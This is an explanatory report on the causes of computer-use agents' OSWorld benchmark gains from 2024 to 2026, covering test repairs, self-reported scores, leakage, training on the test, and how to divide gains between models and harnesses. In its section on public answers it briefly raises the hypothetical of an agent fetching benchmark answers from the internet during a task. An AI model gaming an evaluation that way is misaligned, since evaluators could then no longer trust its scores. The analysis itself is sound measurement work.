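# What caused the gains of computer-use agents from 2024 to 2026

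## What are computer-use agents, and how far did their scores rise?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or similar actions. Most automation relies on programming interfaces, which let one program call another. A computer-use agent instead works through the windows, menus and buttons that people use, so in principle it can operate old, closed or specialised programs that have no programming interface. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the first public trial of this ability in a leading general model. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced a similar system three months later.

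The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop running Ubuntu Linux. When it appeared in April 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks. By the summer of 2026, the best scores were between 86% and 90%. In between, the underlying models, their training, the software around them, the computation they could use on each task, and the test itself all changed. Some of these changes, such as repairing a faulty task, can raise scores only once. Others may raise scores repeatedly as developers supply more of the same input, such as training tasks. How long scores can keep rising depends on how much of the gain comes from each kind of change.

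### One task, step by step

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld's tasks and gives this one as an example: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The task starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free program much like PowerPoint. It runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset.

The model operates this machine only through ordinary software called the harness, which sends it the instruction and a screenshot. The model writes out some reasoning, perhaps that the column of small slide pictures on the left is the place to select slides, and ends with one action, a click at a point on the second-last picture. The harness carries out the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The second-last slide now has a highlighted border, so the model next clicks the last picture while holding Shift.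 It then right-clicks and chooses the menu entry for duplicating slides. If a click lands in the wrong place, the next screenshot shows it, and the model can try to correct the mistake. Once the two new slides appear, the model issues a special action to signal that it has finished.

The actions are simple. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counts eleven basic operations in the original set-up, including typing, dragging, scrolling and waiting. An example in *ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, pairs a sentence stating the intention to open the Tools menu in Impress with a command to left-click at the point (251, 68).

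A program then inspects the machine. *OSWORLD*, the paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues that introduced the test, describes 134 different checking functions. One compares the agent's spreadsheet with a reference copy, and another reads the browser's stored data to check whether Amazon's cookies have been deleted. Only the machine's final state counts, so an agent can pass by taking unusual steps, but it usually scores zero if it makes a mistake on the last click.

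### The parts that can improve

Developers can work on several parts of this loop largely separately. They build the agent from a base model, a general vision-language model that takes in text and images and writes text. A stronger base model reads the screen more accurately and has learned more about how programs behave. Grounding is the narrower skill of turning an intention such as "press Save" into the correct position on the screen. An agent that lacks it can click in the wrong place even when its plan is right.

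Training for computer use often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate trajectories. A trajectory is an ordered record of the screenshots, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task. People can record trajectories, or a model can generate synthetic ones. In a variant called rejection fine-tuning, the model imitates only its own successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks live, and training makes the actions from rewarded attempts more likely. This depends on a supply of verifiable tasks, which, like those in OSWorld, have a fixed starting state and a program that checks whether the agent completed them.

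The harness supplies screenshots, tools, memory and limits, and may include helper models that plan, click or check. A model's native score is its score with a plain harness and no helpers. Test-time compute is the computation used during a task, whether for more steps, more reasoning or more attempts. A step limit caps the number of actions or turns. Most published scores are pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which overstates an agent's performance in real use, where nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. In best-of-N, the agent makes N attempts and a judge, often another model, chooses one to submit.

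### OSWorld as first published

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the 369 tasks, mostly from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. Of these, 268 use one application and 101 use several. The applications are a web browser, an e-mail program, a video player, an image editor, a code editor and the LibreOffice suite. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible because the software cannot do what the imagined user asks, and the right response is to report that.

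The tasks are short by the standards of office work. Epoch AI, drawing on an analysis of the minimum clicks and keystrokes required, reports that the median task needs six actions and only about 5% need more than fifty.

As a human baseline, Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds per task. This is a modest bar because the students were capable but not practised users of the programs. Epoch AI also assumes that some of their failures were due to unclear instructions, invalid tasks and lack of motivation.

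The best agent in the paper, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps. It worked from the accessibility tree, a text listing of windows, buttons and labels made mainly for screen readers, and received no screenshots. Agents working from screenshots alone scored much lower, with Google's Gemini Pro Vision at 5.80%, GPT-4V at 5.26% and Claude 3 Opus at 2.42%. The agents' scores also varied widely between groups of tasks. GPT-4 completed about a quarter of the tasks in the group covering the browser, e-mail and video player, but under 4% of the office tasks, while people completed between 70% and 75% in every group.

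Xie and colleagues traced the failures to two main weaknesses. The models could not reliably find the right coordinates for a click, and they knew too little about how particular programs work. They also tended to repeat the same action and to get confused by unexpected windows. GPT-4V's score more than doubled, to 12.17%, when it received the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, which is some direct evidence that it had trouble reading the screen. But Gemini Pro Vision did worse with the same help. The researchers also took 28 tasks on which an agent did well, with a 50.79% success rate, and moved the windows, shrank them, or cluttered the screen with other programs. Success fell in all three cases, at worst to about 15%, which suggests that the agent relied on windows being in their usual place.

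### The scores from 2024 to 2026

Two lists cover most of the period since. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the test maintainers' workbook of results up to 7 August 2026. Steel.dev's list runs up to October 2026 and consists mainly of scores that developers reported for their own systems. The settings for the early commercial agents come from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* and OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), and those for the most recent agent in the table come from *Qwen-CUA* by Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026). Scores from July 2025 onward are for OSWorld-Verified, a repaired release of the test. A dash means no step limit is given with the score.

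| Date | Agent | Score | Step limit | Who ran the test | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4, reading the accessibility tree | 12.2% | 15 | OSWorld's creators | Xie and colleagues |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 14.9% / 22.0% | 15 / 50 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Jan 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | 200 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 50 | Maintainers | Yutori |
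| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 100 | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | – | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of 10 attempts | 72.6% | 100 | Maintainers | Yutori |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | – | OpenAI | Steel.dev |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (multi-part system) | 90.2% | 100 | Maintainers | Yutori |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | Maintainers | Yutori |
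| Aug 2026 | Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% | – | Its developers | *Qwen-CUA* |

The best agent of April 2024 completed about 45 of 369 tasks, and Claude Fable 5 completed about 310 of 361. (The maintainers let testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.) The usual summary, a rise from 12% to 86%, slightly understates the change because the earlier agent read text, while the later one saw only screenshots. Screenshot-only agents scored below 6% in April 2024.

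Different step limits make the early scores in the table hard to compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained seven points when Anthropic adjusted the prompt and raised the limit from 15 steps to 50. OpenAI's agent scored 38.1% with up to 200 steps, but Steel.dev lists it at 32.6% with 50. At 50 steps, the best score rose by about eleven points between October 2024 and January 2025, less than half the 23-point gap between the headline figures of 14.9% and 38.1%.

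Longer attempts cannot account for most of the rise, though. Limited to 15 steps and working only from screenshots, Claude 3 Opus scored 2.4% in April 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 42.9% in October 2025. The comparison is rough because the test changed during that period and the models differ in size. But scores rose eighteenfold under the same tight step limit, so much of the rise is probably due to better models and better training.

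The date when agents overtook people depends on which figures one accepts. A start-up, the AGI Company, reported in October 2025 that its own system scored 76.26%. In the maintainers' workbook, the first score above the human figure of 72.36% is Agent S3's 72.6% in December, which required ten attempts per task and a judge to choose among them. Single models passed the human figure in early 2026, when their developers reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March. The human figure dates from before the repair, and nobody in these lists has measured people on the repaired tasks, so "above human level" is a loose description of scores this close to it.

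Developers' own figures look fairly trustworthy where the test's maintainers have checked them. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers later got 62.9%. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 85.0% and 86.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, with 78.5% from Anthropic, which had by then revised its harness, and 72.1% from the maintainers. The August workbook has no entry for Qwen-CUA-Max's reported 87.6%, and XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains the test, helped build the agent. The exact number therefore warrants some caution, although a smaller model from the same family and several rival models score within a few points of it.

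Differences that small between the top scores mean little anyway. If the 361 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, a single score near 86% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Qwen-CUA-Max is six tasks. The 90.2% is a different kind of result because it came from what XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page classes as an agentic framework, a structured workflow around one or more models. That framework could also write and run code, whereas the maintainers ran Claude Fable 5 without that option.

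Neither list has a score above 90.2%. The newest models mostly appear elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, which covers a separate test. Epoch AI reports that this test's tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

### Scores on other tests

Scores also rose on WebArena, a test older than OSWorld with 812 tasks on working copies of shops, forums and similar websites. Before January 2025, the best agent using only screen, mouse and keyboard had completed 36.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent then reached 58.1%, while people completed 78.2%. In the comparison that Qwen Team and XLANG Lab published in August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 65.6% and Qwen-CUA 64.2%.

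Qwen-CUA outscored Qwen3.7, Alibaba's general model from a few months earlier, on all eight tests in the same comparison. The score rose from 35.5% to 64.5% on ScienceBoard, which uses professional research software, and from 57.1% to 69.2% on MacAgentBench, which runs on macOS rather than Linux. An agent that had only learned OSWorld's particular tasks would not show gains like these.

Scores on WebArena have risen much more slowly, however. From the Computer-Using Agent to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score rose by about 11 points on WebArena and about 41 on OSWorld, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% in the same comparison. Part of the difference is that the WebArena score started higher and had less room to rise. OpenAI also included tips about each website in its 2025 prompts, which may have slightly inflated that starting score. Even so, GPT-5.5 is about nine points below the human score on WebArena and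 six points above it on OSWorld. A general improvement in using computers would not obviously produce that pattern, so some of the OSWorld rise probably has causes specific to OSWorld.

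## How much of the rise comes from changes in the tests?

An OSWorld score is the share of tasks that pass an automatic check, so changes to the tasks or checks can raise it even if the agent stays the same. Fixing a wrong answer key lets correct work pass, and rewriting a vague instruction can remove guesswork. Scores can also fall for reasons outside the agent, for example when a website changes its layout and the checking program can no longer read the page. OSWorld's maintainers have altered its tasks repeatedly since April 2024, most heavily in July 2025.

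### The July 2025 repair

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says that about ten people spent roughly two months on the repaired release and worked through some 300 reported problems. Many reports came from companies whose agents the test ranks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A developer has more reason to report an error that lowers its agent's score than one that raises it, so the repairs probably raised scores more often than they lowered them.

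Shopping and travel sites had begun to block automated visitors, and booking tasks had run out of valid dates. Other tasks had unreliable set-ups. One asks the agent to paste a picture at the cursor, which a script first moves down a document by pressing an arrow key eight times. If LibreOffice had not finished loading when the script ran, the cursor was in the wrong place before the agent began. Many checkers also rejected valid answers. For example, a request to double-space the first two paragraphs doesn't specify what to do with the empty line between them, and the repaired checker accepts either choice.

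XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checkers and rewrote instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. Epoch AI describes a larger change, with most instructions and checkers updated in July 2025 and about another 10% of instructions updated since then.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. This understated the score of an agent called UI-TARS by 28 points in that section. Those 13 tasks make up about 3.5% of the whole test.

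### Agents scored on both versions

The most direct evidence comes from agents scored on both the original and the repaired test. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten. Their scores rose by 1.8 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.8 to a gain of 13.2. But the extremes may come more from different step limits than from the repair. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 6.8 points lower on the repaired test, but it had up to 200 steps on the original and 50 on the repaired one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.2 points higher, rising from 30.7% to 43.9%, but on the repaired test alone its score ranges from 31.2% with 15 steps to 43.9% with 50.

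*GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) gives the step limits for many of the older scores. With these and the maintainers' results, which Yutori reproduces, we can compare seven agents at equal step limits.

| Agent | Step limit | Original test | Repaired test | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0% | 35.6% | +7.6 |
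| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 25.8% | +1.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |
| Computer-Using Agent | 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% | −1.3 |

The average gain is 2.8 points and the median is 1.2. Much of this could be due to chance. In *SoftwareGym* (2026), one model scored 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5% in three runs on the same 244 OSWorld tasks with an unchanged setup, a spread of about four points. Only the top two gains in the table are clearly larger than that, and even those may partly reflect differences between the developers' harnesses and the maintainers'.

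Fixing a task raises an agent's score only if the agent can do the task, so the same repairs would probably raise Claude Fable 5's score more than the score of any agent in this table.

### What a point on OSWorld measures

Even on a stable test, a higher score does not necessarily mean that an agent uses the screen better. Epoch AI's review found that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal, where a user types commands, and that in another 30%, scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. About 10% of tasks have serious errors, and about 10% depend on live websites. One reviewer categorised every task, and a second checked a random sample. The published percentages are based on how often the two agreed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes how a separate successor test addresses the reliance on live websites, with self-hosted services and numbered releases.

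In one task, the agent can use code instead of clicking. The agent must fill each empty cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value directly above it. The spreadsheet is already open, and the agent needs the screen mainly to learn which file it is. It can then fill the gaps with a few lines of Python, where a person would work through the cells by hand. The check does not penalise this, and Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python's spreadsheet packages during a different task. Some researchers now supply such tools deliberately. The harness in *OpenForgeRL* (2026) includes a command line and a file editor, so the model can change a data file without opening an application.

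Another task is hard because its instruction is ambiguous. It asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a single group, so "first textbox" could mean the whole group or only its top box. One reviewer found the wording too ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer, which is to align the text in the top box. An agent that controlled the program perfectly would still fail if it guessed wrong. Epoch AI noticed that people who knew the conventions of slides or code were less likely to find such instructions too ambiguous. A model that has learned more of these conventions could therefore score higher without getting better at operating the program.

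So part of the rise may come from better coding or better guesses about what people mean, but the scores limit how large that part can be. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed all of the 45% of tasks that a terminal or scripts can largely handle, it must also have passed about three quarters of the remaining tasks, which need the screen, to reach 86% overall. Claude 3 Opus scored 2.4% overall in April 2024, so it can have passed at most about 4% of those screen tasks. The split is approximate because the tasks changed in between, but the gain in operating software through its interface is still very large.

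Some of the serious errors raise scores and others lower them. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the agent must zoom out "a little bit", but the checker accepts any lower figure, even an unreadable 10%. Another task is to find hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pick-up and return times of noon, which aren't in the instruction.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) reviewed 57 attempts that OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures. In eight of them, the checker had rejected a valid solution, and two more involved broken tasks. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. The test was therefore at fault in 17.5% of the reviewed failures, but the sample is small and the true rate could be well above or below that. The review covered no successes, so nobody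 knows how many passes are undeserved. Scores near 90% are hard to interpret when about a tenth of the tasks are defective.

### Self-reported scores and public answers

Developers who test their own agents can also change the test. XLANG Lab complained in 2025 that testers kept their own versions of the environment and that some modified tasks to get higher scores. It responded with an official list, but the entries are not always independent runs. Xie and colleagues explain that developers can let the maintainers run their code or, if they belong to an institution the maintainers trust, send in their own records.

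Self-reported scores often come with few details. Steel.dev notes that Xiaomi gave no step limit, number of runs or harness settings for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The maintainers' checks have mostly confirmed Anthropic's own figures, though, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists that model at 72.5%, close to the maintainers' result, so the gap between their result and Anthropic's figure probably comes from Anthropic's revised harness and not from easier tasks.

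Leakage is harder to measure. Anyone can download OSWorld's tasks, checkers and answer files. In July 2025, XLANG Lab moved the answer files to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. The maintainers also publish the trajectories behind verified scores there. The test machine is connected to the internet, so an agent could in principle fetch the answer during a task, though Epoch AI knew of no case of this.

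Training on the test is a more ordinary risk, and some researchers do it openly. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) used only OSWorld-Verified tasks for reinforcement learning and reports its main results on the same test, with two other tests held out. *ComputerSD* used 222 tasks for both training and evaluation and held out 139, all from the browser and multi-application groups. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports results only for tasks that do not overlap with those used to produce its training trajectories.

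These precautions cover only the researchers' own training. The base model's earlier training on web text may have included the tasks or their answers, and synthetic training tasks may closely resemble test tasks. The held-out tasks also run on the same desktop and mostly the same programs. A team that keeps whichever version of its agent scores best on OSWorld is fitting the agent to the test, even if it never trains on the tasks.

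### New tasks and a different way of grading

*OpenComputer* (2026) offers a better check because its desktop tasks are new. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of them, compared with its reported 75.0% on OSWorld. Two small open models fell much further, EvoCUA-8B from 46.1% to 10.9% and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B from 52.3% to 5.7%. A harder test would be expected to hurt weaker agents more, so this does not prove leakage. But the drops are steep enough to suggest that the small models' skills, unlike most of GPT-5.4's, are closely tied to OSWorld's programs and kinds of task.

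*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) changed both the tasks and the grading. Its 305 new tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the whole trajectory and judges which subgoals the agent completed. A task counts as done if the agent completed every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible. The model matched the human verdict on 94.1% of subgoals, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%).

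Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. Closer grading could account for the 7.7-point gap, but so could differences in the tasks. The tasks in this test use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 on OSWorld, and 79 of them test agents on different versions of Linux and its desktop. Wang and colleagues did not regrade any OSWorld attempts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from grading.

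OSWorld-Pro scores the same attempts in two ways, which shows the effect of grading alone. Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals and 75.7% of whole tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and 74.8% of whole tasks. A new grading rule can thus move a score by 10 to 18 points and reverse a ranking with no change in the agents.

Comparing scores on OSWorld and OSWorld-Pro is more useful for testing whether ability carries over to other desktop work. MiniMax M3, an open model, scores 75.2% on OSWorld, only eight points behind Claude Opus 5. On OSWorld-Pro it scores 28.9%, which is 47 points behind, and on the tasks with different versions of Linux it scores 10.1%. It often missed the button it was trying to click. For some models, a high OSWorld score does not reliably predict how well they do other desktop work, but the strongest models keep most of their score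 on OSWorld-Pro.

### How much the test could explain

Scores rose about 74 points, from 12.2% in April 2024 to Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August 2026. Repairs to the test probably account for 3 to 10 of those points. The low estimate is the average change among the seven agents scored at equal step limits, and the high estimate is the largest change among them plus about two points for later repairs. The true figure could be somewhat higher if stronger agents benefit more from the repairs.

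The human baseline gives a much higher upper limit. Students completed 72.4% of the original tasks, so at least that share was possible. If every task they failed was faulty and has since been repaired, the repairs could have added at most 28 points. This is surely too high, since some of the tasks they failed must have been possible.

Familiarity with OSWorld may also have raised scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each score about seven or eight points lower on new tasks. If familiarity explains that whole difference, adding it to the implausible 28 points for repairs gives 36 points, just under half of the rise. With the more realistic figure for repairs, the total is at most about 18 points, or a quarter of the rise. Neither total is a strict limit, because the new tests differ from OSWorld in difficulty as well as content.

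Scores also rose on the repaired test alone. With 100 steps and only screenshots, the maintainers' results range from 3.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model from early 2025, to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. The best result for a single model without added coding tools was 43.9% when the repaired test came out in July 2025, so about 42 points of the rise came after the main repair. The later rewording of a tenth of the instructions could explain at most about ten of those points, if every change turned a failure into a success.

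## How can a gain be divided among its causes?

Changes to the test cannot explain most of the 42-point rise since July 2025. Developers often changed their models, training and harnesses at once, but three kinds of evidence can help separate these causes: ablations within one project, comparisons of systems that differ in one respect, and trends across many models.

### What each kind of evidence can show

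In an ablation, developers add or remove one component of their own agent and measure the change. Because they keep everything else the same, this is the best evidence that a component caused a gain. But the result applies only to that agent at that stage of its development, and it does not explain the effects of anything the developers did not vary.

Outsiders can instead compare finished systems, even those built on commercial models they cannot retrain. In the maintainers' results, which Yutori reproduces, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 23.0% with a plain harness and 56.0% with the Agent S2.5 harness, both with 100 steps. The model is the same, so the 33-point difference must come from the harness and any helper models in it.

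A gain is hard to divide among its causes because two systems rarely differ in only one respect. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares its EvoCUA-8B, at 46.1%, with another laboratory's Step-GUI-8B, at 40.2%. Both teams started from the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the base model doesn't explain the 5.9-point gap. The paper concludes that the gap isolates the contribution of its training method, but the teams also used different data, and EvoCUA-8B had 50 steps against Step-GUI-8B's 100. The gap therefore reflects the combined effect of these differences.

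Trends cover the most models, including the best closed ones, and they can sometimes rule out an explanation. For example, Claude models' scores rose eighteenfold under a 15-step limit, so longer attempts were not the main cause of their progress. But newer models tend to be better in many ways at once, and a trend cannot show which of these mattered. Even a plausible explanation for a rise on OSWorld, such as more accurate clicking, can be wrong. EvoCUA-32B scores 15.7 points above its base model on OSWorld but about 7 points below it on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of grounding, so something other than a general improvement in grounding must have raised its OSWorld score.

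### EvoCUA, stage by stage

EvoCUA-32B is a good example of an ablation because its developers, mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, published the gain from each stage. They started in late 2025 from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open general model from Alibaba that scores 41.0% on OSWorld-Verified. By January 2026 their agent scored 56.7%.

| Stage | What the developers did | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
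| Complete action set | Added missing operations, such as holding Shift while clicking | 4.84 |
| Initial imitation | Fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 high-quality trajectories | 2.62 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Trained it on its own successful attempts, with redundant steps removed | 3.13 |
| Learning from failed attempts | Trained it to prefer a better action at the step where an attempt went wrong | 3.21 |
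| Second round | Repeated the previous two stages | 1.90 |

The gains add up to exactly 15.7 points, but they were not all measured in the same way. The base model had 100 steps, while the finished agent had 50. Xue and colleagues measured the effect of the action set by comparing two fine-tuned models, one with the new actions and one without, so that figure does not show what the actions would add to the original base model. They also note that success rates vary between runs even when the model always chooses its most likely output, because the simulated computers respond with different delays. Gains of two or three points are no larger than the variation between runs that other researchers have seen.

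The ablation also leaves most of the score unexplained. The base model scored 41.0%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model of the same size from the previous generation, scored 5.9% in the same comparison. Whatever Alibaba changed between the two generations added more than twice as many points as EvoCUA's five stages combined.

Each figure is the gain from a stage after all the earlier ones, so a different order of stages could have produced different shares. Initial imitation teaches the model to restate the goal, describe the screen and check its work before finishing. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on successful attempts, which probably contain some of the same habits. If it had come first, initial imitation would have had less to add.

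The team's results on a second base model, OpenCUA-72B, support this. Rejection fine-tuning added 3.69 points when it followed initial imitation, and the full sequence of stages added 10.67. In an earlier experiment without initial imitation or learning from failures, three rounds of rejection fine-tuning added 8.12 points. Those three rounds used far more data than a single stage would, so the comparison changes more than the order of stages. Still, rejection fine-tuning alone produced about three quarters of the gain that the full sequence produced with several methods.

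The largest stage in the table, worth 4.84 points, does not apply to OpenCUA-72B, because that model could already hold down a key while clicking. The gain therefore reflects what the starting model lacked as much as the value of adding the action.

Removing components can give different answers from adding them. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, tested a harness whose main agent works through code and passes the few tasks that need a mouse to a helper. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 20.6% to 26.9%, a gain of 6.3 points. They then removed one part at a time:

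- Making the main agent operate the screen itself cost 8.4 points.
- Removing the written plan and the summaries of earlier work cost 5.6 points.
- Removing an independent check of the finished work cost 3.8 points.

These losses total 17.8 points, nearly three times the gain from the whole harness. This is probably because the parts depend on one another. Removing one makes the others less useful, so adding up the losses counts the same benefit more than once. Some of the excess may also be due to chance, since 3.8 points on this test is only four tasks.

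### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order in which the factors could have been added, so no single order has to be chosen. The shares always add up to the total gain, and a factor that never changes the score gets a share of zero. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the method to the written procedures that agents follow, and notes that researchers already use it widely to measure the importance of a model's inputs and the value of its training data.

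Two factors can be changed in only two orders. The example below combines two Claude models with a commercial harness, made by the company Pointer, that lets the model run code as well as click.

| | Native score | With the Pointer harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 83.6% |

The score rises by 11.5 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the model changes first, the better model adds 5.9 points (72.1 to 78.0) and the harness then adds 5.6 (78.0 to 83.6). If the harness comes first, it adds 9.4 points (72.1 to 81.5) and the better model then adds only 2.1 (81.5 to 83.6). The Shapley value of each is the average of its two gains, which is 4.0 points for the model and 7.5 for the harness.

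On these numbers, the harness accounts for about two thirds of the gain, but the native scores come from different testers. The maintainers measured Claude Sonnet 4.6's native score and both Pointer combinations, each in a single run. The 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 is the launch figure, given in AlgeriaTech's *A Release Aimed at Agents, Not Chat*. Anthropic later reran its models with a repaired harness, and the native scores rose to 78.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Steel.dev, and 82.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to gentic.news. With these figures, the total gain shrinks to 5.1 points, of which 3.2 are credited to the model and 1.9 to the harness. Most of the credit moves to the model, although neither the models nor Pointer's results have changed, because a harness's share depends heavily on how good the "plain" harness was.

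Random error in the scores also affects the division. With two factors, each Shapley value has about the same random error as a single score if the errors in the four scores are independent and similar in size. A two-point error would be half of the model's 4.0-point share.

The number of combinations to measure doubles with each added factor, so five factors require 32. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common harness parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its own work. The tasks were written questions, not computer use, and were scored from 0 to 1. With a small open model, on questions that draw on several documents, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177. Planning had a value of −0.029, meaning that adding it made the agent slightly worse on average.

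Liu's results partly support simpler methods. A formula that gives each part one fixed effect, whatever the other parts are, accounts for about 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations. But much of that is because tools matter far more than anything else, and the fixed effects do not carry over to other tasks. Reflection added almost nothing on the document questions but ranked second to tools on school mathematics. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) also found that the shares of planning, reasoning and action varied with the task.

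Nobody is likely to test every combination of stages in a full training recipe. For EvoCUA's five stages, that would mean training up to 32 models, and the project had already used more than a million accelerator hours across about a thousand experiments. Some combinations are also impossible, because a second round of training requires a first.

### When one factor changes the value of another

The better model alone adds 5.9 points to the starting score, and the Pointer harness alone adds 9.4. Together they add 11.5 points, which is 3.8 less than the 15.3-point sum of their separate gains. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The gains overlap, probably because Claude Opus 4.7 can already do some of the tasks for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 needs the harness. The Shapley value subtracts half of the 3.8 points from each factor's separate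 gain. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the data makes it the correct one.

A harness often helps a weak model more than a strong one. Agent S2.5 added 33 points to o3, which was poor at operating a screen by itself. Agent S3, a later version, averaged 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 in single attempts, almost the same as the 66.3% that Anthropic reported for the model without Agent S3.

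StateAct is a counterexample. Yang and colleagues found that it added 6.3 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld 2.0 but only 2.8 to that of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those gains amount to only about seven tasks and three tasks, but the result is plausible because a harness that relies on long stretches of code and delegation can help only a model that can use them. Liu saw something similar with reflection, which lowered the score of a small model that already had tools and raised the score of a larger one by the same amount.

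Sometimes the causes hardly interact. EvoCUA's training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 30.6% to 46.1% and the 32-billion-parameter one from 41.0% to 56.7%, gains of 15.5 and 15.7 points. Model size and training therefore get almost the same shares of the total gain whichever is credited first.

### The ceiling

Measuring each cause's share in percentage points also assumes that every point is an equal improvement. A rise from 12% to 17% eliminates about 6% of failures (5 of 88 per hundred tasks), while a rise from 78% to 83% eliminates about 23% (5 of 22). Late improvements can therefore look small in points even when they fix a large share of the remaining failures, and causes that acted early will tend to get more of the credit.

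However, counting failures is only one way to compare gains, and using the odds of success (successes per failure) reverses the result. The early rise from 12% to 17% improves the odds by about 50%, while the later rise from 78% to 83% improves them by about 38%. StateAct's results also depend on the scale. Its gain in percentage points was more than twice as large for Claude Opus 4.8 as for the other model, but both models completed about a third more tasks than before.

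The ceiling explains only part of the overlap in the Pointer example. The harness removes about 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and about 25% of Claude Opus 4.7's, so it helps the weaker model more even after adjusting for the stronger model having less room to improve.

### Hidden inheritance

An ablation shows the stage at which an agent gained a skill, but the skill may have originated elsewhere. For EvoCUA's initial imitation, Xue and colleagues produced trajectories with existing models, including Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA. They also used a vision-language model to write the training tasks and their checkers, and another model to flag redundant steps in successful attempts. The 2.62 points for initial imitation therefore include some skill that other developers had already trained into those models.

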